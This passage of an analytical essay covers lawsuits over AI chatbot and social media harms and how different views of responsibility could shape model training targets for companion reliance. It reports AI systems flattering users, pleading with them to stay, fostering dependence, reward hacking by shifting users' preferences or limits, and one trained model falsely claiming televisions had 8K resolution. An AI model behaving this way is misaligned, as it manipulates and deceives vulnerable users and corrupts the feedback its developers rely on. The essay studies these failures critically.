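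In November OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, it was his misuse of the product (Booth, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*). A summary by the news aggregator Particle News, *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*, adds that OpenAI cited risk factors he had before using ChatGPT, more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot had pointed him to help, and Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms.

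OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The misuse defence looks weak if the misuse was only that a distressed teenager confided in a chatbot, because OpenAI could easily foresee that. It would be stronger if the evidence showed that he deliberately got round the safeguards, but a jury would still have to decide how easy OpenAI had made it to get round them.

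OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals to help as evidence that the safeguards often worked and that Adam had plenty of warnings, while the family could cite them as evidence that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and kept the conversation going. Causation is probably OpenAI's better argument, since a jury may find it hard to tell what would have happened to a vulnerable boy without ChatGPT. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in late April can't have contributed to his death, because the company released it afterwards, but the family can still object to how earlier versions behaved.

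OpenAI has since introduced parental controls. In California, claimants can use a later improvement like this as evidence that the earlier design was defective, but not as evidence that the company was negligent. This is one reason to bring a design defect claim as well as a negligence claim.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

On 3 February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Coordination puts one judge in charge of cases that share facts and legal questions, but each claimant must still prove their own injury. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to manage them.

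The claimants who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT fostered harmful dependence through five features: memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to continue conversations, and constant availability. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the allegation about human-like mannerisms better than the one about memory. A claimant would have difficulty describing a safer version without constant availability, which is a large part of what makes an assistant useful, but wouldn't have that difficulty with sycophancy or pressure to continue conversations.

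By July, lawyers were telling the court that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more cases followed in San Francisco on 14 October. In one, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. As of 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, 2026, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

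In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to wait for the state courts (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He decided only that the state cases would not settle every claim before him, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

The defences will work better in some cases than in others. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His illness raises the question of how much harm would have happened anyway, but he says he shared the delusions with ChatGPT, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no sign of his vulnerability.

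A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Comparative fault fits this case more naturally because jurors can ask whether a sensible adult with his symptoms would have relied on a chatbot.

OpenAI can't blame the claimant's own use of ChatGPT when the injured person never used it. A woman has sued over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

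### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

A jury has heard some of these arguments in a social media case. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, had been on social media "all day long" as a child, and had become addicted, which made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

Kaley's lawyers blamed the design of the platforms and left out what people had posted there. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the lawyers pointed to endless feeds, videos that start by themselves, and notifications. The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

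The main claim against Meta and Google was negligence, not strict product liability. *Meta and Google verdict offers roadmap for future liability claims* (Waughn, 2026) explains that the jury had to decide whether the companies had designed their platforms with reasonable care and whether they should have warned users and parents. The claimants used Meta's internal research, including the Project Myst study, to argue that the companies knew about harms to young users and concealed them.

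Meta replied that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. According to its data, she had averaged about one minute a day since 2020 on YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Both companies also pointed to safety tools that users could have switched on.

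On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to give adequate warnings. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than California requires in a civil case. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages ($2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube).

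The minute-a-day figure covers only one YouTube feature, introduced when Kaley was already a teenager, and leaves out her earlier years on the rest of the site. Taken alone, it makes the verdict against YouTube surprising.

### How the jurors treated other causes

The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. The *Verdict Form* on damages had lines only for these two companies, whose shares had to add up to 100%, and none for Kaley, her parents, TikTok or Snap. The split therefore does not mean that jurors weighed Kaley's conduct and found her blameless.

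When a claimant's own negligence is at issue, California juries can use a different form, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence*. They use it to decide whether the claimant was negligent, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and what percentage of responsibility she bears. Kaley was 6 when she started on YouTube, so the companies might have gained little from blaming her. A case like Maya's would probably need this form.

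In Kaley's case, other causes were relevant to the question of causation. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta required jurors to decide whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to her. They answered the same question about YouTube. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation*, California courts have refused to define "substantial" precisely but have suggested that an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" contribution is not enough.

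Under the state's standard instruction on multiple causes, a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor (Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025)). So Meta had to persuade jurors that Instagram had added little or nothing to Kaley's troubles; showing that she had a difficult childhood was not enough. The jurors could still have allowed for her childhood when they set compensation at $3 million, because the companies owed money only for harm they had helped to cause.

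Future defendants may try to have jurors put part of the fault on parents. In *Doe v. Coronado Unified School District* (2026), a negligence case against a school district, a California appeals court held that the trial judge should have let jurors assign part of the fault to the claimant's parents. In California, each defendant normally pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, which cover losses such as pain and distress. If jurors put 30% of the fault on the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot, the company would pay $300,000 less on every $1 million of such damages, even if the child had done nothing wrong.

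The parties in later social media cases are already arguing about how much jurors should hear about claimants' families. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute over whether to tell jurors about alleged domestic violence. Such evidence may reveal another cause of a teenager's depression. It may also lead jurors to blame the family for harm that the platform's design made worse, or to feel more sympathy for the child.

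### After the verdict

On 9 June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of its content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Kaley, quotes her as also finding substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard" for young users' rights and safety.

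Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed six days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The verdict does not bind other courts, but lawyers use early trials like this one, known as bellwethers, to estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

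The next bellwether claimant, a minor from Florida known as R.K.C., dropped his claim against Meta on 22 July, days before jury selection. He had reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap, but Meta said it paid him nothing. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta had argued that he opened his accounts only about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook.

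If those figures are right, his case was much harder to prove than Kaley's. Jessica Nall, a technology lawyer, told the newspaper that light use wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim but makes it harder to show that an addictive feature caused the harm. The claimant may then have to blame harmful posts, which brings back the legal protection that a design claim was meant to avoid. Maya would have less trouble showing causation, since her logs would record three hours of use a night.

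R.K.C.'s withdrawal is still weak evidence about whether the design theory is sound, because claimants also drop cases for tactical reasons. Meta did settle with another claimant that autumn, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant in that trial (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta and YouTube argue that it also covers the features that organise, recommend and display those posts. Their argument has some merit, since an endless feed would not keep people scrolling without posts to look at. But a company can choose to end a feed after fifty posts without judging their content. Judge Kuhl held that Section 230 does not protect such design choices, and noted that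 the jury had been told repeatedly to ignore content.

Section 230 seems to fit chatbots less well, because the company's own model writes the replies. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only reworks text that other people supplied, including the user's prompts. That argument might help when a chatbot repeats a false statement from a website. It helps much less when the replies contain flattery or pleas for the user to stay, because no third party wrote those messages to her.

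Social media companies can also argue that arranging posts is expression protected by the First Amendment. Judge Kuhl rejected this defence too, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), but her reasoning about feeds and notifications would not automatically apply to a chatbot's praise.

A chatbot company that invokes both Section 230 and its own freedom of speech has to be careful about whose words it says the chatbot produces. Section 230 protects the company if the words came from somebody else, but its free speech claim is strongest if the words are its own. Character.AI avoided part of this difficulty in *Garcia* by relying on users' right to receive the chatbot's output.

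Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies the internet, told the Daily Journal that he was not giving much weight to any of the bellwether results until the appeals courts had addressed both defences. His caution seems right for the legal theory. But if the claims survive the appeals, the evidence about what the companies knew will still matter in later trials.

### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and cases that other families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the companions were defective, whether they caused the deaths and injuries the families alleged, or whether the children or parents shared any fault.

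A settlement doesn't show that the company was at fault. Character.AI may have expected to lose, or wanted to avoid years of legal bills and publicity. Families may accept an offer because a trial would make them relive a child's death while the company's lawyers searched their home life for other causes. Settling guarantees them something, but other families lose the chance to see the company's documents and learn how a jury would have judged that evidence.

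### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states object in particular to assurances to parents, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app.

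Reliance is a secondary issue in these suits. The states allege that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence, and they cite as evidence that some of its models are sycophantic and imitate human emotion. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states have yet to prove these allegations.

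Suing over deception largely avoids defences based on the user's conduct or history. A state suing over a misleading safety claim usually has to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers, not that it caused a particular person's illness, so it matters much less whether one teenager broke the terms of use or had been depressed for years. The states gained a similar advantage over the tobacco companies by suing for their own costs. In March 2026, the day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury sided with the state in a case about children's safety on Meta's platforms and set a penalty of $375 million, more than sixty times what Kaley won.

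OpenAI will have other answers, for example that a general promise to care about safety is too vague to be false. Deception claims are also limited as a way to prevent harmful reliance, because they target what a company says about its product. If a court ordered OpenAI only to stop misleading parents, the company could change its age rating and advertising without changing the model.

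## What each view of responsibility asks of model training

To change the model itself, a developer has to change what its training rewards. Training needs a score for each reply or conversation, so the developer has to turn an idea such as "respect the user's choice" into something a computer can calculate. Each of the four frameworks suggests a different score, which needs different data and has different loopholes.

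Loopholes matter because training favours whatever raises the score, even if the developer would object to it. This is usually called reward hacking, and a standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) describe a social version, in which an AI uses social cues to shape people's preferences in ways that lead to longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of their well-being. An assistant that made Maya lonelier would similarly increase her need for its company.

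### Autonomy: the approval of an informed user

On the autonomy view, the developer should reward honest information and respect for the limits Maya sets. It should not penalise an attachment that she endorses on reflection.

The developer can't get this score from a thumbs-up given at midnight. It would have to explain to volunteers how it trained the model and what is known about the effects, then ask them during the day whether they approve of particular past conversations. It would also need a record of each person's limits, and test questions with known answers, such as whether the model missed the person yesterday. A model trained this way would tell Maya that it doesn't wait for her, remind her of her bedtime, and keep talking if she still chose to stay up.

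Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would also choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This protects choice well, but people who don't see that they have a problem are unlikely to choose the coach.

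The easiest way to game the target is to influence the limits the user sets. If the score falls whenever Maya stays up past her chosen bedtime, the model can raise the score by encouraging her to set her bedtime at three in the morning. The developer can prevent that by having her set it on a screen the model can't affect, but it is much harder to prevent the model from gradually changing what she approves of.

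### Choice architecture: influence that survives disclosure

Under the ethics of choice architecture, a model should make it easy for users to leave and must not influence them in ways they would reject if they knew about it. Developers can score the first requirement fairly easily by ending thousands of test conversations with a goodbye and having people label whether each reply contains a plea, a tease or another question.

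Scoring disclosure is harder because nobody wrote down why a trained model gives one reply rather than another. The developer can get some idea by comparing two versions of the model. If people talk to one version for ten minutes longer but don't find it more useful, an accurate label would be "this version keeps people here longer". The developer could show volunteers that label and ask whether they object.

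The resulting model would say goodbye when the user does. It would also avoid the subtler pressure that Chen and Hiniker found in the rest of the conversation, where companions called the relationship irreplaceable or made their love depend on how much the user put into it. Some cases are hard to label. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A good friend might say the same. The remark becomes worrying if the companion sides against her family every time, but a label on a single reply can't show that pattern.

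If the score counts only what happens after a goodbye, the model can learn to prevent goodbyes by putting its teasers earlier. If the score rewards short conversations, the model may push people to leave, much as the model trained on "Love" reactions began ending chats unnecessarily. A better measure would compare the time people stop with the time they had said they wanted to stop, and count a large gap in either direction as a failure.

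### Addiction research: scores that arrive weeks later

Because of present bias, the developer has reason to distrust ratings that users give in the moment. It would instead score conversations by how users are doing weeks later, check whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and reward the model for helping them keep to their earlier plans.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed that the timing of a rating can matter. They trained small models to advise simulated shoppers, with a larger model playing both the shopper and the judge. When the judge rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One model learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction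 and real benefit rose together. The model trained on these later ratings also did better on both measures in a study with human participants.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. It leaves out what the adviser told the shopper, so the adviser gains nothing by being overly positive. But these shoppers had fixed wishes, and a table of product features contained the right answer, while no such table exists for what four months of nightly chats will do to Maya's friendships.

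A late score also doesn't show which of several thousand replies led to the outcome. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways around this, listed here from least to most resource-intensive. The first is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as comforting someone without endorsing their view of events. The second is to train another model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third is to compare whole histories and prefer those that end with less regret.

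They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though no single reply would get a bad score.

A model trained on such signals would, with Maya's permission, remember her plan, notice that she had failed twice to cut down, and ask what got in the way. But missing answers can distort the target. Suppose 80 users rate their month 7 out of 10 and 20 rate it 2, for an average of 6. If those 20 leave and ignore the questionnaire, the average rises to 7 even though no one is better off. The developer would have to follow up with the people who left, who are the least likely to reply.

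A developer that can't wait weeks could at least change the question it asks users to "was this helpful?" In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that people rated relationship-seeking models more engaging but no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones. Asking about helpfulness may therefore give less of an advantage to warmth for its own sake, though it would still not detect dependence.

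### Defect law: fewer severe cases and better records

A developer preparing for a product liability claim would test alternative designs and record why it chose one. It would also limit foreseeable severe failures separately, because an average score can hide them.

The training data would come from incident reports and tests of foreseeable cases, such as a suicidal user, a 14-year-old claiming to be an adult, or someone whose delusions are getting worse. The model would learn to recognise these cases, avoid deepening the user's isolation and direct people in danger to human help.

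Testing for rare failures takes many conversations. If a model completes 10,000 test conversations without a severe failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. To show reliably that an alternative version cuts the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the developer would need roughly 470,000 test conversations with each version. Simulated users make tests of this size practical, but they may not behave like people in distress.

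The records should include the versions the company rejected. Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same tests after every major update. This history would help a court judge whether a safer design was available.

A company can game this target by defining "severe" narrowly, training on the test cases, or teaching the model to send unhappy people away. Sending them away would reduce recorded failures, but some of them would turn to a worse product or tell nobody about their troubles.

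### Which Maya counts

All four targets rely at some point on what users want, and the product may change that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what this does to the mathematics of training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function R scores each action, and the AI maximises the total. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same action can earn a different score from the person it has influenced:

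total = Rθ(week 1) + Rθ(week 2) + … + Rθ(last week)

The developer has to decide which θ, or version of the user's preferences, to use in each week. Suppose Maya's assistant can either cling to her or hold back over four weeks. Every version of Maya scores holding back at 0. Maya currently scores a clinging week at −10, but one such week makes her more attached, and she then scores a clinging week at +6.

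| Whose scores count | Four weeks of clinging | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maya as she is during each week | −10 + 6 + 6 + 6 = +8 | Cling |
| Maya before it began | 4 × −10 = −40 | Hold back |
| Maya at the end | 4 × 6 = +24 | Cling |

The objective in the first row resembles that of recommender systems that maximise clicks as they happen. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary training on human ratings to the last row, because people judge a reply after it has had the chance to influence them. That objective would reward even one week of clinging.

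Counting only the original Maya's preferences can lock people into wishes they no longer hold, even though it looks safer. If the developer first measured her preferences after she became attached, it would score clinging at +6 a week indefinitely, even if she later wanted her old life back. An early ambition can also be a mistake. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his first wish would keep him writing even though it made him miserable.

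The result also depends on the length of time measured. Using the first row's method, clinging scores −4 over two weeks, so the assistant would hold back, but +2 over three weeks, so it would cling. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, if an AI can score higher on average with the changed person, changing them becomes worthwhile over a long enough period. But short periods can miss later harm, as when clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. Measuring Maya's well-being over weeks would therefore catch delayed regret, but it would also give the model more time to gain from changing her.

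The four frameworks favour different versions of Maya. Autonomy gives authority to an informed, reflective Maya, so somebody has to estimate what she would think. Addiction researchers usually side with the Maya who made the plan. Choice architecture suggests comparing her with the person she would have become without the AI's influence, but for a chatbot that could mean silence, a plain reply or no product at all. Defect law requires a choice between these versions least often, since hardly any version of Maya would want a severe injury.

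Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find none that reliably avoids bad influence without being too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing. This would rule out clinging, but it would also stop the assistant from encouraging Maya to see her friends if the attached version of Maya minded even slightly.

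People's views do seem to change in this way. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used relationship-seeking models for a month rated their AI 14 points closer to a friend, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, than those who used relationship-avoiding models. Their belief that AI is actually conscious was also 5 points stronger, an effect that a single conversation did not produce. A developer's survey of long-term users therefore partly measures the product's own effect on them.

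In their essay, Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI with a person's goals while taking into account how the two influence each other. They describe three dilemmas: how to weigh a person's present self against their future self, how to tell the person's own choices from the AI's influence, and how to balance companionship with AI against companionship with people. They relate these dilemmas to basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection to others).

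The essay does not explain how to weigh these needs against each other. Maya's chats may ease her loneliness tonight but leave her with fewer friends next year. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing selves. A developer could likewise rule out the clearest abuses, such as encouraging Maya to drop her friends, before settling the harder cases.

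### Four replies to one message

Suppose Maya writes at midnight, "You're the only one I can talk to. Stay up with me." Models trained on the four targets might answer like this:

| Target | Reply |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | "We can keep talking if you want to. I'm software, so I don't get tired or lonely, and I can be too quick to agree with people. Do you want to pick a time to stop, or leave it open tonight?" |
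| Choice architecture | "That sounds lonely, and I'm sorry. You can write if it helps, and you can also go to bed without losing anything. I don't need company." |
| Addiction research | "You told me you wanted to be asleep by midnight, and that the last two attempts fell apart around now. Tell me the worst of today, then let's stop. Tomorrow lunchtime we can work out what keeps going wrong." |
| Defect law | "I'm sorry it feels that way. Are you having any thoughts of hurting yourself? If you are, please contact a crisis line or someone near you now. If not, I can help you write to a friend, but I don't want to keep you up." |

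None of the replies accepts the role of her only confidant or pleads with her to stay. They differ most in their assumptions about her. The autonomy reply treats her as someone having a late night, and if she doesn't set a time to stop, she may still be talking at three in the morning. Its remark about agreeing too quickly is honest but awkward at midnight, and would help her more when she first signs up.

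The choice architecture reply puts the least pressure on her but also helps her the least, since someone with nobody else to talk to needs more than permission to leave. The addiction reply is the most useful if she asked the assistant to remember her plan. If she didn't, she may feel watched and stop confiding in it.

The defect-law reply would annoy many people who are only lonely. Being asked about suicide is unlikely to harm them, since a 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that the question makes people more suicidal. But a model that asked every sad person every night would soon sound scripted.

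The offer to help her write to a friend could improve any of the replies. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 American adults in their early twenties to design a chatbot for emotional difficulties. Participants wanted it to help them prepare for conversations with other people. One had already used AI to plan what to say in a difficult conversation and how to leave if it went badly. This is modest evidence of what users want, because the researchers had told participants in the study's scenarios that the chatbot was not meant to replace comfort from another person.

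If Maya's earlier messages suggest danger, the suicide question should come first. Otherwise, I would start with the addiction reply if she had agreed to the reminders, or with the choice architecture reply and the offer to write to a friend if she had not.

### Warmth and accuracy

All four replies are kind, and there is some evidence that training for kindness makes models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations after rewriting the replies to sound warmer. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' across questions about facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When a dejected user said that the Earth is flat, one warm model sympathised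 and agreed.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates changed by amounts ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported that instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

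Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that warmth does not explain the declines. They trained three models on a similar but larger set of conversations without changing the tone, and performance often fell at least as much as it did with warm rewriting. One model's score on school mathematics dropped from 82% to 55%. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between casual conversations and the tests.

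Then they built a smaller training set closer to the tests and made two versions of it. One was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was pushing a mistaken opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the losses shrank. On a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, however, the uniformly warm version scored worse than the original for all three models, and worse than the version with varied tone:

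| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

So warmth probably doesn't cause every loss that follows warmth training, but Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that using warmth everywhere makes models less honest under pressure. Matching tone to task won't completely solve Maya's case, because she needs comfort and an accurate opinion in the same reply, for instance when she asks whether her friends have given up on her. The developer would have to score comfort and accuracy separately, so that the model can't make up for a false answer by being nice.

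### Coldness and sudden withdrawal

A developer could avoid some of these problems by making its model cold, but that can hurt people too. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI. Among those who did, 15.8% of those with the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Someone who makes a friendly gesture and gets a formal reply may feel rebuffed.

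The harm is likely to be greater when a warm model suddenly becomes cold. *Affective AI Safety* (Chandra et al., 2026) describes research on a policy change at Replika, after which users mourned the old companion, saw the altered one as a different being, and thought less of it. A developer who wants to reduce reliance should therefore first remove the model's pleading and undeserved praise, keep its familiar manner where that does no harm, and give users notice of larger changes.

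### False alarms and private data

A model can also be too quick to treat users as dependent. "Talking to you helps" might come from someone who can't cope alone, but it is also an ordinary way to say thank you. If training rewards the model for backing away from every such remark, the model will rebuff many users who are doing fine and teach those who are struggling to hide what they feel.

Training targets that focus on severe harm make needless interruptions more likely. Suppose the developer counts a missed crisis as 1,000 times worse than a needless interruption. The model will interrupt whenever it estimates the chance of a crisis at above about 1 in 1,000, and near that threshold almost no one it interrupts will be in crisis. The weighting may still be right if the interruption is one gentle question, but it is much harder to defend if the model ends the conversation.

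Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding gradually to patterns that recur or build on each other. In their study, only 9.8% of users' messages showed any behaviour relevant to overreliance, and no single behaviour was reliably associated with harm. They found that open models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, but they are unsure how well this would work for behaviours that few users showed. After several late nights, the assistant might mention to Maya that she had wanted to stop earlier, and suggest outside help only if her sleep or work was suffering.

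Detecting a pattern requires a history, and Maya's would include what she confided, how she slept and which of her plans failed. Anderson and colleagues accept that collecting data on outcomes could become surveillance, and they want any such data to be minimal and voluntary. One option is to train only on conversations from a paid panel of volunteers, though volunteers may be unrepresentative. Another is to run the detector on the user's own device and show the result only to her. This is at least technically plausible, since Nguyen and colleagues ran their models locally to keep donated chats away from outside companies.

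Keeping records for defect claims also conflicts with privacy. Chat logs could help Maya prove her case, but she may prefer to delete them. The company can keep its test results, old model versions and reasons for design decisions without keeping everybody's private conversations. Maya could save her own conversations if she wanted to sue.

### What training cannot fix

Some objectors say developers can solve these problems in the surrounding product without changing the model. Anderson and colleagues reply that product features will keep working against a model trained to win approval. They are right about praise, which the model produces in almost every reply, but retraining the model can't stop a goodnight message that separate software sends.

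Model training also doesn't determine pricing. A company that charges by use earns more when Maya stays up, and this can affect the product even if the model has no information about money. Namvarpour and colleagues found that subscriptions, memory limits and outages could turn teenagers' emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. They call for memory that users control, histories that users can take elsewhere, and practical and emotional support for leaving. A well-trained model could explain these options to a user, but the company has to build them.

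Age checks need more than a model's guess based on how someone writes. When Namvarpour and colleagues tested software that picked out posts likely to come from teenagers, it missed about a quarter of the relevant ones in a sample of 1,000. An AI companion might do better with months of conversation, but it would have to analyse children's private messages to identify them as children. Checks at sign-up or through a parent's account avoid some of this, but they require adults to prove their age.

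The company also decides which model to release. Suppose it trains ten versions on a carefully designed well-being target, tests them on users and launches the one that brings the most users back the next day. It has still selected for retention, and the version it picks may be the one that best exploits a loophole in the well-being target.

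## What developers now specify and measure

Outsiders rarely learn why a company released one version of a model instead of another. They can, however, read its specification, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its system cards, which report how particular models did on the company's safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most detail about reliance.

### Two standards for acceptable reliance

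Anthropic trains Claude using a specification it calls a constitution, which it treats as the final authority on Claude's character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Reliance is a problem if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest. Claude should still give emotional support to people who come to it for that, while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support.

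This is the user-autonomy view, in nearly the words philosophers use. Maya's reliance would probably fail the test, since she has tried twice to cut down. But Claude would have to know about those attempts, and she may never mention them.

Other passages draw on other views. Askell and Carlsmith share addiction researchers' concern about compulsion. They want Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, and they point out that people don't return to such friends compulsively. Their warnings against flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation fit the ethics of choice architecture. They are least sympathetic to the habits that defect law encourages. They don't want advice "driven by fear of liability", and they worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

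The comparison with a friend leaves out the limits on a friendship. A friend who talked to Maya for three hours a night would soon need sleep, and would have other people to see. Claude has no such limits, so somebody has to decide how much time with it is good for her.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' real-world ties to its specification, the Model Spec, under which the model should support people's connections to others even if they see the model as a companion. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. With users who are known or predicted to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships.

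OpenAI's rule concerns what the model does, whereas Anthropic's standard concerns what the user would approve of. OpenAI's rule suits the ethics of choice architecture and defect law because a tester can check a reply against it without knowing the user's deeper wishes. But a model could follow that rule every night while Maya became dependent without any encouragement. Anthropic's standard covers that case, but it requires the model to guess what someone would think after calm reflection. The stricter rules for teenagers rest on the assumption, which Mill also made, that a child's approval counts for less than an adult's.

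A specification is also only a statement of intent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Other companies

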